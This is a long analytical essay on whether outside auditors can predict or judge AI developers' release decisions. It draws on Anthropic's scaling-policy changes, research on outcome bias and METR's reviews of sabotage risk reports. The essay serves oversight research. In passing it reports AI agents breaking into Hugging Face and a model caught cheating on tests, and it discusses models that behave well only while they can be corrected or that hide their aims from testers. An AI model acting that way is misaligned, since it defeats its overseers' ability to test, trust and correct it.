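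In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their deployment, whenever it couldn't comply with the safeguards for the relevant level. It added in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to do so. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

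The promise had an exception from the start. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception a lot. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. From then on, anyone predicting a pause also had to predict what rivals would do.

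Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the main promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It also committed Anthropic to treating a model as having crossed a threshold if the company couldn't show that the model was far enough below it.

That rule predicted Anthropic's upgrade in May 2025. The company decided that it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low, so it activated its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger security against theft of the model. But in the same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reasoned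 that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of people getting around the filters. Someone working from the previous version would have correctly predicted the upgrade but expected it to cover those insiders too.

The next important threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross it. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. An auditor who repeated every test still could not have known what the company would decide about the next model.

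Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised regular risk reports explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, along with a public list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". It dropped the general promise to pause, and its remaining promises to delay depend on where its competitors stand.

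Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of carrying out the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must also approve the risk report if the argument for going ahead rests heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. An outsider could previously at least start from a rule that required the developer to stop, but now mostly has to predict the judgement of a few people.

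### Why Anthropic changed the rule

Anthropic's official reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, gave a longer explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), stressing that the views were his own. One of his main complaints is that the old rule distorted the company's risk assessments. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unilaterally, which could have been extremely damaging to it. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities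 or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

In the invented example, the committee's estimate of 0.8% was fixed and only its tolerance was unknown. But if a rule requires the company to shut down its main project when the estimate is above 1%, the people making the estimate have a strong reason to arrive at 0.9%. The auditor then has to predict the estimate too, even though the limit is in writing.

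Karnofsky also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered it in May 2025. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial and other work, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky had once imagined a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to protect people and late enough to persuade governments to act. He now thinks that was a mistake, and that a company pausing alone in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm.

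Anthropic's leaders also thought there was a reasonable chance that, within two years, its models would reach thresholds that called for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. He doesn't believe any frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

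If he is right, the old rule was a good guide to the company's decisions when the company could follow it and stay competitive, as in May 2025, but a bad one when following it would have meant losing its competitive position. An outsider would most want to rely on the rule in the second situation.

Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document. But he has very low confidence that he could turn them into firm conditions, because so much depends on the political environment and on which evidence other people would find convincing. An auditor with complete access could read the document and learn a lot about how he thinks, but she still wouldn't know what the political environment will be when the decision comes.

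### Does a rule that its author can rewrite predict anything?

Some critics of the change argued that outsiders could never have used the old promise to predict when Anthropic would pause. The company's leaders could always change the policy, so a pause depended on whether they thought it was a good idea at the time. On this view, outsiders have to predict what a developer will want if it can rewrite its own rules.

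Karnofsky replies that he always saw the first policy as something to revise, and Anthropic did say in 2023 that it would update it. He also accepts that people could easily think the company had committed to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But even an outsider who knew from the start that the policy would change could not have known that the promise to pause would be dropped.

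The history gives the critics a fair amount of support. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. Some changes followed a failure to comply. In 2024, Anthropic reported finishing a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said, plausibly, that the delay had improved the tests and that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. It also redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times in 2026. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold wouldn't be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic says this threshold has been difficult to define. None of this shows bad faith, but a forecaster has to predict the next version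 of the policy as well as the next model.

The critics' conclusion is still too strong, because changing a rule has a cost. Williams and Freund argue that the pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of deploying a model without adequate safeguards, since doing so would have drawn public scrutiny and possibly regulators. They don't expect the same reaction to a risk report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends going ahead. (They were less worried about losing the commitment than some others were, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause.)

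Suppose the invented committee has published a risk limit of 1%, which it is free to rewrite, and the next model's estimated risk is 1.1%. Without the published limit, the committee would release the model if its tolerance were above 1.1%, which has a 40% chance. With the limit, suppose the committee would be embarrassed enough by rewriting it to do so only if its tolerance exceeded the estimated risk by at least 0.2 percentage points. It then releases the model only if its tolerance is at least 1.3%, which has a 20% chance, and the auditor's expected Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.16. The limit makes the committee easier to predict even though it isn't binding, provided the auditor has a reasonable idea of how embarrassing the change would be.

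Karnofsky gives some evidence that the prospect of embarrassment influences developers. He believes Anthropic's models became harder to trick into helping with weapons than they would have been without something like the policy, because many teams with other priorities knew this was a public goal. After the company published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, staff considering a change often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. He hopes the new public goals will have a similar effect, but he isn't sure.

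Written rules also make changes visible. Anthropic's board must approve any new version of the policy, and the company must publish it and log the differences. Outsiders know that the promise to pause is gone because Anthropic had put it in writing. If it had been an informal understanding among executives, they could have abandoned it without anyone outside noticing.

### How well do people predict expert decision-makers?

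The United States Supreme Court is a useful comparison because its decisions are consequential, its deliberations are secret and many people study it for a living. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger, Kim and colleagues, 2004) tested legal experts against a simple statistical model over the Court's term that began in October 2002. Before the lawyers argued each case, both predicted whether the Court would uphold or overturn the lower court's ruling.

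The model used only six facts about a case, such as the court it came from, its area of law and the kind of party that appealed. The researchers had fitted it to 628 earlier decisions by the same nine justices. The 83 experts were law professors and appellate lawyers who predicted cases in their own fields, usually three to a case, and could read whatever they liked.

The model correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes and the experts 59%. They were about equal on the votes of individual justices, at 67% for the model and 68% for the experts. The Court overturns roughly two-thirds of the rulings it reviews, so someone who always guessed "overturn" would usually have beaten the experts too. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) built a model that used only information available before each decision, and it correctly predicted about 70% of the Court's outcomes over almost two centuries.

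The experts knew far more about each case than the model did, but that knowledge didn't help them predict the result. Another thousand documents may not improve an auditor's forecast either. A record of how the same people decided similar cases may help more. For comparison with the invented committee, a forecaster who is right 75% of the time and gives each prediction a probability of 75% has an expected Brier score of about 0.19.

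The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect, because neither the experts nor the model had access to the Court's private deliberations. An embedded evaluator who attended meetings and read drafts would be more like a law clerk who has seen the justices' draft opinions. By the last week before a ruling, that clerk would surely be right more than 75% of the time. Forecasts become more accurate as the decision approaches, but they also give less warning.

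In other respects a developer is harder to predict than the Court. The justices could either uphold or overturn a ruling, and the same nine people had already done so hundreds of times. A developer can release a model, delay it, restrict it to some customers or change the safeguards, and it makes only a few major release decisions a year. Its executives can rewrite the policy they are applying, and they watch their competitors while they decide. Someone who always predicted "release" might usually be right, but would miss the exceptions that matter most, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

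### What auditors need predictions for

One use of a forecast is advance warning. If an auditor expects a company to release a dangerous model next month, she can warn its board or, where the law allows it, a regulator. A rough forecast may be good enough for this. At a 70% chance of release, a warning is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about 1.4 times the harm the warning would cause (1 ÷ 0.7). A much lower probability would justify a warning about a possible catastrophe.

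Forecasts also matter to people who rely on a company's commitments. A government may hold off on regulation because developers have promised to restrain themselves, or an employee may take a job because of a promise to pause. Both need to know whether the company will keep its word when doing so hurts its business. An auditor can't certify this in advance, and the history of Anthropic's policy suggests that she shouldn't try. She can report who has the power to change a promise, how often the company has changed others like it, and whether it has ever kept one despite serious harm to its business. People can then decide how much to rely on the promise.

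Auditors could measure how good their forecasts are by recording a probability before each decision, keeping it sealed until afterwards and then scoring it. An auditor whose true expected score was 0.21 would need about 84 forecasts before her average was likely to be two standard errors, a common threshold, from the 0.25 she would get by always forecasting 50%. A company with a few major releases a year would take decades to provide that many decisions. Evaluators could reach that number sooner by pooling forecasts across companies and including smaller decisions, such as whether a team will get permission to relax a filter.

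Much of auditors' work doesn't require prediction. They can check whether a company followed its own framework and whether its published reasons for a release match its internal ones. Anthropic already commits to an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedural commitments, but this review doesn't cover the substance of its decisions.

The outsider can also ask the developer to make itself easier to predict. Before testing begins, the developer could record what result would make it delay a release, so that any later change of mind would be documented. It could also give notice before changing its safety framework. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object beforehand. Thirty days' notice would give them time to respond, even to a change nobody had predicted.

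## Could an outsider who saw everything tell whether a decision was good?

An auditor can judge a decision afterwards, without having predicted it, by reading everything the committee knew and asking whether it chose well. With that much access, she would probably recognise a reckless decision, such as releasing a model after ignoring a failed safety test. In closer cases, two auditors could read the same files and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

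### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was good. A surgeon can be right to recommend an operation that kills the patient, and driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey tested whether people judge the quality of a decision separately from its outcome. They gave 20 University of Pennsylvania students descriptions of 15 medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Every student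 rated both versions, which were placed far apart in the list.

The risk was 8% in both versions, and the students understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. They still gave his decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the successful decisions scored 0.70 higher on average. The students rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. When Baron and Hershey asked, students said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

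Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 692 people and also found that the outcome changed how people rated the decision (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023).

Like the students, an auditor with full information knows both what the decision-makers knew and how things turned out. Someone with less information can reasonably give the outcome more weight because, as Baron and Hershey explain, a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, especially if he has a reason to hide it. A member of the public who hears that a model helped someone build a weapon is justified in suspecting that the developer was careless, but an auditor who has read the developer's files can check whether it was.

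Knowing the outcome can also change how likely it seems to have been. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, reprinted from 1975) reports an experiment in which people read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some were not told the outcome. The others read an extra sentence that presented one of the four as the true one, and this outcome varied between groups.

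One passage described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. On average, readers who weren't told the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21%. Readers told that the British won gave them 57%, and those told that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, readers who were told an outcome rated it more likely than readers who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

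The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers rated this fact as highly relevant if they thought the British had won, but not if they thought the Gurkhas had. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, but they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

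FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work and one successful attempt, which had 890 participants. On this evidence, outcome bias looks better established than hindsight bias. The two may also need separate remedies. *Looking back on the London Olympics*, by Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, describes them as independent influences on how people evaluate decisions, so a reviewer who correctly works out that a disaster had only a 1% chance might still be too harsh on the people who accepted that chance.

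### Reviewing a decision after an incident

Anyone who now reviews the controls OpenAI had on its agents before July 2026 knows that the agents broke into Hugging Face. If a reviewer found a message from June in which an engineer warned about weak network controls, it would look like an obvious warning that the company ignored. To find out how obvious it was at the time, she would also have to read the other warnings from that month, including those about problems that never occurred, and see how many looked just as serious.

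Telling reviewers to consider what was known when a decision was made probably isn't enough to make them fair. *Trust the process not the product* (2019), a research summary for probation staff from the Colorado Division of Probation Services, gives case reviewers this sensible advice. But knowing the outcome still affected the judgments of Baron and Hershey's students, who already believed that outcomes shouldn't count, and of Fischhoff's participants, who were explicitly told to ignore what they knew.

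Hiding the outcome from reviewers would work better. A developer could give them the file on each of several decisions, as it stood on the day the decision was made, without revealing which one led to an incident. This would be feasible for small incidents that never reached the news. For larger ones, an embedded evaluator could write and seal her verdict on the day of the decision.

Auditors would also need to review decisions that turned out well, which, as Baron and Hershey point out, people don't usually investigate. If a developer makes ten equally reckless decisions and only one leads to an incident, an auditor who investigates only incidents will find one bad decision, which the developer can describe as an isolated mistake. A random sample of the decisions that didn't lead to incidents would probably include some of the other nine.

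Even a careful policy can confuse whether a decision was reasonable when it was made with whether it should stand now. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's risk reports to discuss certain past decisions to use a model internally, and whether they appear reasonable in light of noteworthy new information. New information matters a lot for whether Anthropic should keep using the model. But if staff approved the model in March and a flaw was discovered in May, the discovery can't show that the approval was unreasonable unless staff should have looked for the flaw in March.

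### Twenty uneventful releases

A single outcome may be luck, but a developer's whole record is good evidence about frequent problems. If one company's chatbot insults a customer every day and another's does so once a year, a few weeks of records will show the difference. But the record is very poor evidence about rare catastrophes.

Suppose each release by a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each release by a careless developer has a 1% chance. An auditor thinks the developer she is auditing is equally likely to be either kind. The developer makes twenty releases, and none causes a catastrophe.

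A careful developer had a 98.0% chance (0.999²⁰) of getting this far without a catastrophe, and a careless one had an 81.8% chance (0.99²⁰). The record therefore favours "careful" by only about 1.2 to 1 (98.0 ÷ 81.8). The auditor, who started at 50%, should now think there is a 55% chance that the developer is careful, even though the careless kind is ten times as dangerous.

To reach odds of 20 to 1, she would need *n* uneventful releases, where

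(0.999 ÷ 0.99)ⁿ = 20.

This gives *n* ≈ 331 releases, which would take the auditor 66 years to observe at five major releases a year. A careless developer would have a 96% chance of causing at least one catastrophe over that many releases, and the public would probably learn of the carelessness that way before the auditor had enough data to detect it.

A catastrophe is much stronger evidence, because a careless developer is ten times as likely to cause one as a careful developer. But if only one developer in twenty is careless, a developer whose release has just caused a catastrophe still has about a 66% chance of being careful, because careful developers are so much more common. Someone who called that developer careless based only on the outcome would probably be wrong.

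These numbers also hold only if the risk stays the same from one release to the next. But each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so twenty safe releases of weaker models provide even less evidence about the safety of the twenty-first.

### What smaller incidents can add

Auditors can learn faster from near misses and lesser incidents, which happen more often than major ones. For example, an AI agent might get past one security barrier but fail at the next, or a user might extract part of the instructions for a weapon before a filter stops the conversation.

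Suppose there are thirty such incidents for every catastrophe. The careful developer then has a 3% chance of an incident per release and the careless developer a 30% chance. Ten releases without any incident would favour "careful" by 26 to 1, which is better evidence than 331 releases without a catastrophe. Three releases with an incident out of ten would favour "careless" by about 100 to 1.

An auditor can use counts of lesser incidents to compare two companies' risk of catastrophe only if those incidents have the same causes as catastrophes and the ratio of one to the other is the same at both companies. A developer could be careless about stopping its models from telling offensive jokes but excellent at protecting them from theft, so counting the jokes would mislead the auditor about its security.

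The companies must also be equally good at noticing incidents. If the careless developer notices only one in ten, it will record an incident for 3% of its releases, the same share as the careful developer, which notices all of them. The auditor could have every log from both companies and see no difference. She would have to test the monitoring itself, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

An outsider judging a decision about an AI system must assume that the model behaves much the same in minor matters as when the stakes are high. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay for general readers, compares AI systems with cars. A test crash gives a fairly good idea of a real crash, and a steering fault will probably show up on a quiet road. A sufficiently capable AI system, however, might behave well while people can still correct it and badly once they can't. Training that reduces the number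 of incidents could have taught the model to avoid getting caught. The essay presents these as possible problems with advanced systems and gives no evidence of how common they are. These problems matter less for accidents caused by human error or for misuse.

A lesser incident can therefore be a reason for concern even if the absence of incidents is only weakly reassuring. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats lesser incidents in roughly this way. METR had caught Claude Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs of its tests, compared with 5 for the previous model, although it hadn't checked both models for cheating in exactly the same way. Neither this nor the model's other misbehaviour amounted to a dangerous plan. But METR took the examples as some indication that Anthropic's tests had missed other misbehaviour, possibly worse.

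### When everyone agrees on the facts

Suppose two auditors have excellent evidence and agree on all of it. A release will bring 5 units of benefit and has a 1% chance of causing a serious harm. One auditor weighs the harm at 400 units, which makes the expected harm 4, so she thinks the company was right to release. The other weighs it at 800, which makes the expected harm 8, so he thinks the company was wrong.

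Auditors who agree about the model may still disagree about whether a company can impose a risk on people who never consented to it, or whether its profits should count as a benefit. More tests of the model wouldn't settle these moral questions, and a specialist in biological weapons or machine learning has no special authority to answer them.

The two auditors disagree only when the chance of harm is between 0.625% (5 ÷ 800) and 1.25% (5 ÷ 400). At 0.3%, both would approve of the release, and at 2%, both would object. Better testing can therefore resolve many disputes by showing that the risk is outside that range. An auditor can also recognise a bad decision without putting a value on the harm, if the company had another option that was safer and no worse in any other way.

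The auditor could try to avoid the problem by judging decisions against the company's own values. This would catch a company that contradicts itself, for example by refusing a risk in one product and accepting a larger one in another for less benefit. But a company that cared very little about harm to outsiders would pass if it was consistent.

Anthropic's policy leaves it to the company to judge whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic asks formal external reviewers whether its report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, and whether they disagree with any key claims. They also recommend ways to reduce risk and comment on redactions. A reviewer could reasonably treat "the benefits justify the risks" as a key claim and dispute it. But the policy doesn't specify how to weigh a catastrophe against the benefits, so the reviewer would have to decide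 that herself.

### What an insider can see but not prove

Economists who study contracts call something observable if the people involved can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party, such as a court. Oliver Hart and John Moore used this distinction in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) to help explain why contracts leave so much out.

Suppose a restaurant owner and her chef both know that he has stopped trying. If his contract promises a bonus for "real effort", he can still claim it, and a judge who has never been in the kitchen will struggle to decide who is right. The owner would do better to tie the bonus to his hours, which she can prove, even though she cares more about his effort.

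An embedded evaluator may have the same problem as the owner. Suppose she attends a release meeting and can see, as perhaps everyone there can, that the chair made up his mind the day before and is only letting people talk. The chair can still say that he listened and disagreed, and the minutes will show that the committee discussed the objections for twenty minutes. Readers have only the evaluator's word that the discussion made no difference.

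Full access can therefore make the outsider better informed without making her more convincing. She may also be tempted to write mostly about what she can prove, such as who attended the meeting and whether they signed the form, even though she learned about the quality of the decision by watching people.

Auditors can verify an observable fact more easily if they question the people who know it separately and compare their answers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an attempt to do this. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about how it had trained and tested its model, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. METR managed only one interview before it finished the review, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because employees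 who wanted to mislead METR would have had to invent matching stories.

Comparing employees' accounts works better for checking facts than for checking judgements. Two engineers can separately confirm that the company penalised a model for certain kinds of reasoning. But if both say that a release was reasonable, their agreement may only reflect a shared interest in the company's success.

The checklist also showed that a company can be wrong about itself. Anthropic first told METR that training had put only negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out suspicious thoughts. Nobody had properly checked the claim, and when METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An auditor who had seen everything the decision-makers believed at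 the start would have made the same mistake.

In another case, METR had to rely on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for improvements in methods, had gone into its newer models. The estimates were relevant to how capable the models might be, but METR couldn't directly verify them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments between October 2025 and May 2026. The October and March reviews, introduced above, concern sabotage, which means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concerns the danger that a model could automate scientific research, especially in AI.

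| Review | What Anthropic showed METR | What METR accepted | Main disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report and draft internal review; sample test data; answers to the checklist and to further questions; one employee interview | The risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low | The model might pursue bad aims without writing them down, and might recognise when it is being tested |
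| March 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | The risk is very low but not negligible | Tests might have missed misbehaviour; little evidence on the upper limit of the model's abilities; unclear whether it could hide bad aims from testers |
| May 2026, on automated research by Opus 4.6 | An internal review; the questions in a staff survey and details of the follow-up; some results of monitoring for faster AI progress | The risk of catastrophe is very low | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this |

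METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion every time, though its reviews also contain plenty of criticism, especially the May review. Its agreement could look like politeness toward a company it depends on, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the two 2026 reviews. But a veto would have been hard to hide, because METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the reports.

In that case, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's relevant tests, so the tests could no longer rule much out. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

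The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 employees could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

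Five of the 16 didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Three said it was likely and two said it was already possible, as METR's March review had noted. Anthropic asked those five what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, although the summaries it saw gave it no reason to think this had happened. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different". METR considered the published claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

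METR also doubted that even a perfect survey would make the argument work. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction, progress could speed up dramatically without full automation. So METR marked itself "uncertain" on whether showing that the model couldn't fully automate research was enough to call the risk low.

METR (2026) says in its summary of the review that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

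This later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but it can't show that the company had good enough grounds for that conclusion in February. Some of the material Anthropic shared privately made METR less worried, though METR still thought it needed outside evidence before it could call the risk very low. The review comes close to finding that Anthropic reached the right answer before it had sufficient evidence, but it doesn't go that far because METR saw only part of what the company knew.

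It also wouldn't follow that Anthropic should have held the model back. A release could be worthwhile at a risk somewhat higher than "very low" if the benefits were large enough or if waiting would have made little difference to safety. METR didn't examine whether either was true.

The March review also relied partly on what happened after release. METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. How much this evidence should count depends on the claim. If the model could automate a whole field of research, many customers would want to use it for that and somebody would probably notice, so months without any credible report are fairly good evidence that it can't. A few uneventful weeks are much weaker evidence against a rare act of sabotage, for the same reason that twenty uneventful releases are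 weak evidence that a developer is careful.

In all three reviews, METR rated Anthropic's claims about risk on whether the company had presented enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. METR did not judge release decisions in these reviews or in its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. To decide whether Anthropic should have released Opus 4.6 when it did, a reader could learn a lot from METR about the risk but would still have to weigh that risk against the benefits and the alternatives.

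### Doctors judge each other's decisions too

Someone might object that AI specialists could perhaps judge each other's decisions as doctors do. Hospital committees review whether a colleague treated a patient properly, and courts hear expert witnesses on the same question, even though they can't know exactly how the patient would have done with different treatment either.

Doctors can recognise gross errors, such as amputating the wrong leg, but they agree much less about ordinary cases. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 trained specialists in internal medicine review the records of 111 patients who had died in American veterans' hospitals and judge whether better care could have prevented each death. Most of the records went to several reviewers. The reliability of their ratings was 0.34, which means that about a third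 of the variation in ratings came from differences between the cases and the rest came from the reviewers and chance.

Averaging several reviewers' ratings makes the result more consistent. If a single reviewer's rating has a reliability of 0.34, a standard formula gives the average of eight independent reviewers a respectable reliability of about 0.8. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that all eight share.

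Doctors also seem to have outcome bias. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney tested for it in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury, and wrote a second version of each case, identical except for the severity of the injury. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. American courts have a similar reason to be careful when they review company directors' decisions. Under the business judgment rule, they rarely second-guess decisions made in good faith.

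AI auditors have some advantages over doctors. They can rerun the same model with a different filter and see what changes, while a doctor can't try another treatment on a patient who has died. They may also have logs of everything the model did. Both should help them agree on the facts.

In most other ways, AI auditors have a harder job than reviewers of medical decisions. Surgeons had performed many bypass operations, so the doctor in Baron and Hershey's example could say that 8% of patients die from the operation. Nobody has a comparable record of releases from which to estimate the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Doctors also have established standards of care for many conditions, but AI auditors don't yet have similar standards. And in so small a field, it would be difficult to find eight independent reviewers for every major release.

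A checklist would make auditors agree more often, because two people checking whether a company ran a particular test will usually get the same answer. That agreement wouldn't settle whether the company should have released the model. Developers could measure how much that judgment depends on the auditor by having several teams review the same decision separately. If eight teams split five to three, a company that had hired only one of them could have received either verdict.

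## Why can a better decision go unnoticed when there is no competitor to compare?

Even if eight auditors agreed about a release, they would have seen only the result of releasing, not what would have happened if the company had waited. A similar company that waited would give them some idea. Without one, they can miss a better decision in two ways.

A developer may make an unrecognised choice, one that is better than others would have made in its place, without anyone being able to tell. There may also have been an untried option, a better one that was feasible but that no developer took, so nobody knows it was available.

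A better decision can go unnoticed because people see only the result of the action someone took. The problem is worst for restraint, because when restraint works, nothing happens. Suppose a company delays a model for six weeks to fix a filter, and the filter prevents an attack. At the end of the six weeks, the company has lost some revenue and there has been no attack. A rival that released without the filter and was lucky has also avoided an attack, without losing the revenue.

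An auditor with full information can often spot an unrecognised choice by reading the company's reasons. An untried option is harder to spot, because if no decision-maker thought of it, it won't be in the company's files.

### Ten releases and one hard decision

Careful and careless developers usually make the same decision. Suppose the decision is easy in nine situations out of ten, and both kinds of developer release. In the remaining tenth, the decision is hard, and a careful developer holds back 40% of the time while a careless one holds back 10%.

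A careful developer then releases in 96% of all situations (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6), and a careless one in 99% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9). If an outsider sees ten releases and doesn't know how difficult any of the decisions were, she should multiply the odds that the developer is careful by

(0.96 ÷ 0.99)¹⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If she started at 50%, she should now think there is a 42% chance that the developer is careful.

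Now suppose she sees only one release, but knows that the situation was hard. She should multiply the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or 0.67, which takes her from 50% to 40%. One decision that she knows was hard tells her slightly more than ten of unknown difficulty. (These figures use only the developer's choices. Adding the absence of a catastrophe would change them very little.)

Holding back is much better evidence that a developer is careful, favouring "careful" by 4 to 1 in a hard situation. But outsiders can only use this evidence if they know about the decision and the reason for it. The public knows that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it wouldn't hear about a delay to a model that outsiders didn't know existed.

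Companies also delay products because of bugs or a shortage of computing power. If both kinds of developer delay for such reasons in 10% of easy situations, a careful developer delays 13% of the time overall and a careless one 10%. The careful developer is then only 1.3 times as likely to delay, so an unexplained delay is weak evidence of care. The company can say it delayed the model for safety, but a careless company with an embarrassing bug would be tempted to say the same.

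### What a rival's delay can reveal

Suppose two developers finish similar models in the same month, and one releases while the other holds back. If nobody ever holds back in an easy situation, as in the original example, the delay shows that the situation was hard. The outsider can then multiply the odds that the developer that released is careful by 0.67, instead of the 0.97 she would have used without the rival's delay. She doesn't need to know whether the rival is careful, because careless developers also hold back only in hard situations.

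She learns less if the rival releases too. Even a careful rival releases in most hard situations, so seeing it release only lowers her estimate of the chance that this situation was hard from 10% to about 6%.

Ordinary delays weaken this evidence as well. If a careful rival also delays in 10% of easy situations, only 31% of its delays come from hard ones. After an unexplained delay by the rival, the outsider would then multiply the first developer's odds by about 0.90. She would learn a lot more if she knew why the rival delayed, but an auditor who works inside one company usually can't read another company's files.

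An auditor with full access can often tell from the company's own test results that a decision was hard, without comparing the company to a rival. But a careless company may never have run the test that would have worried it, so the decision would look easy from its files. If a rival ran that test and stopped, the auditor has a reason to ask why this company didn't run it.

### An option that nobody tried

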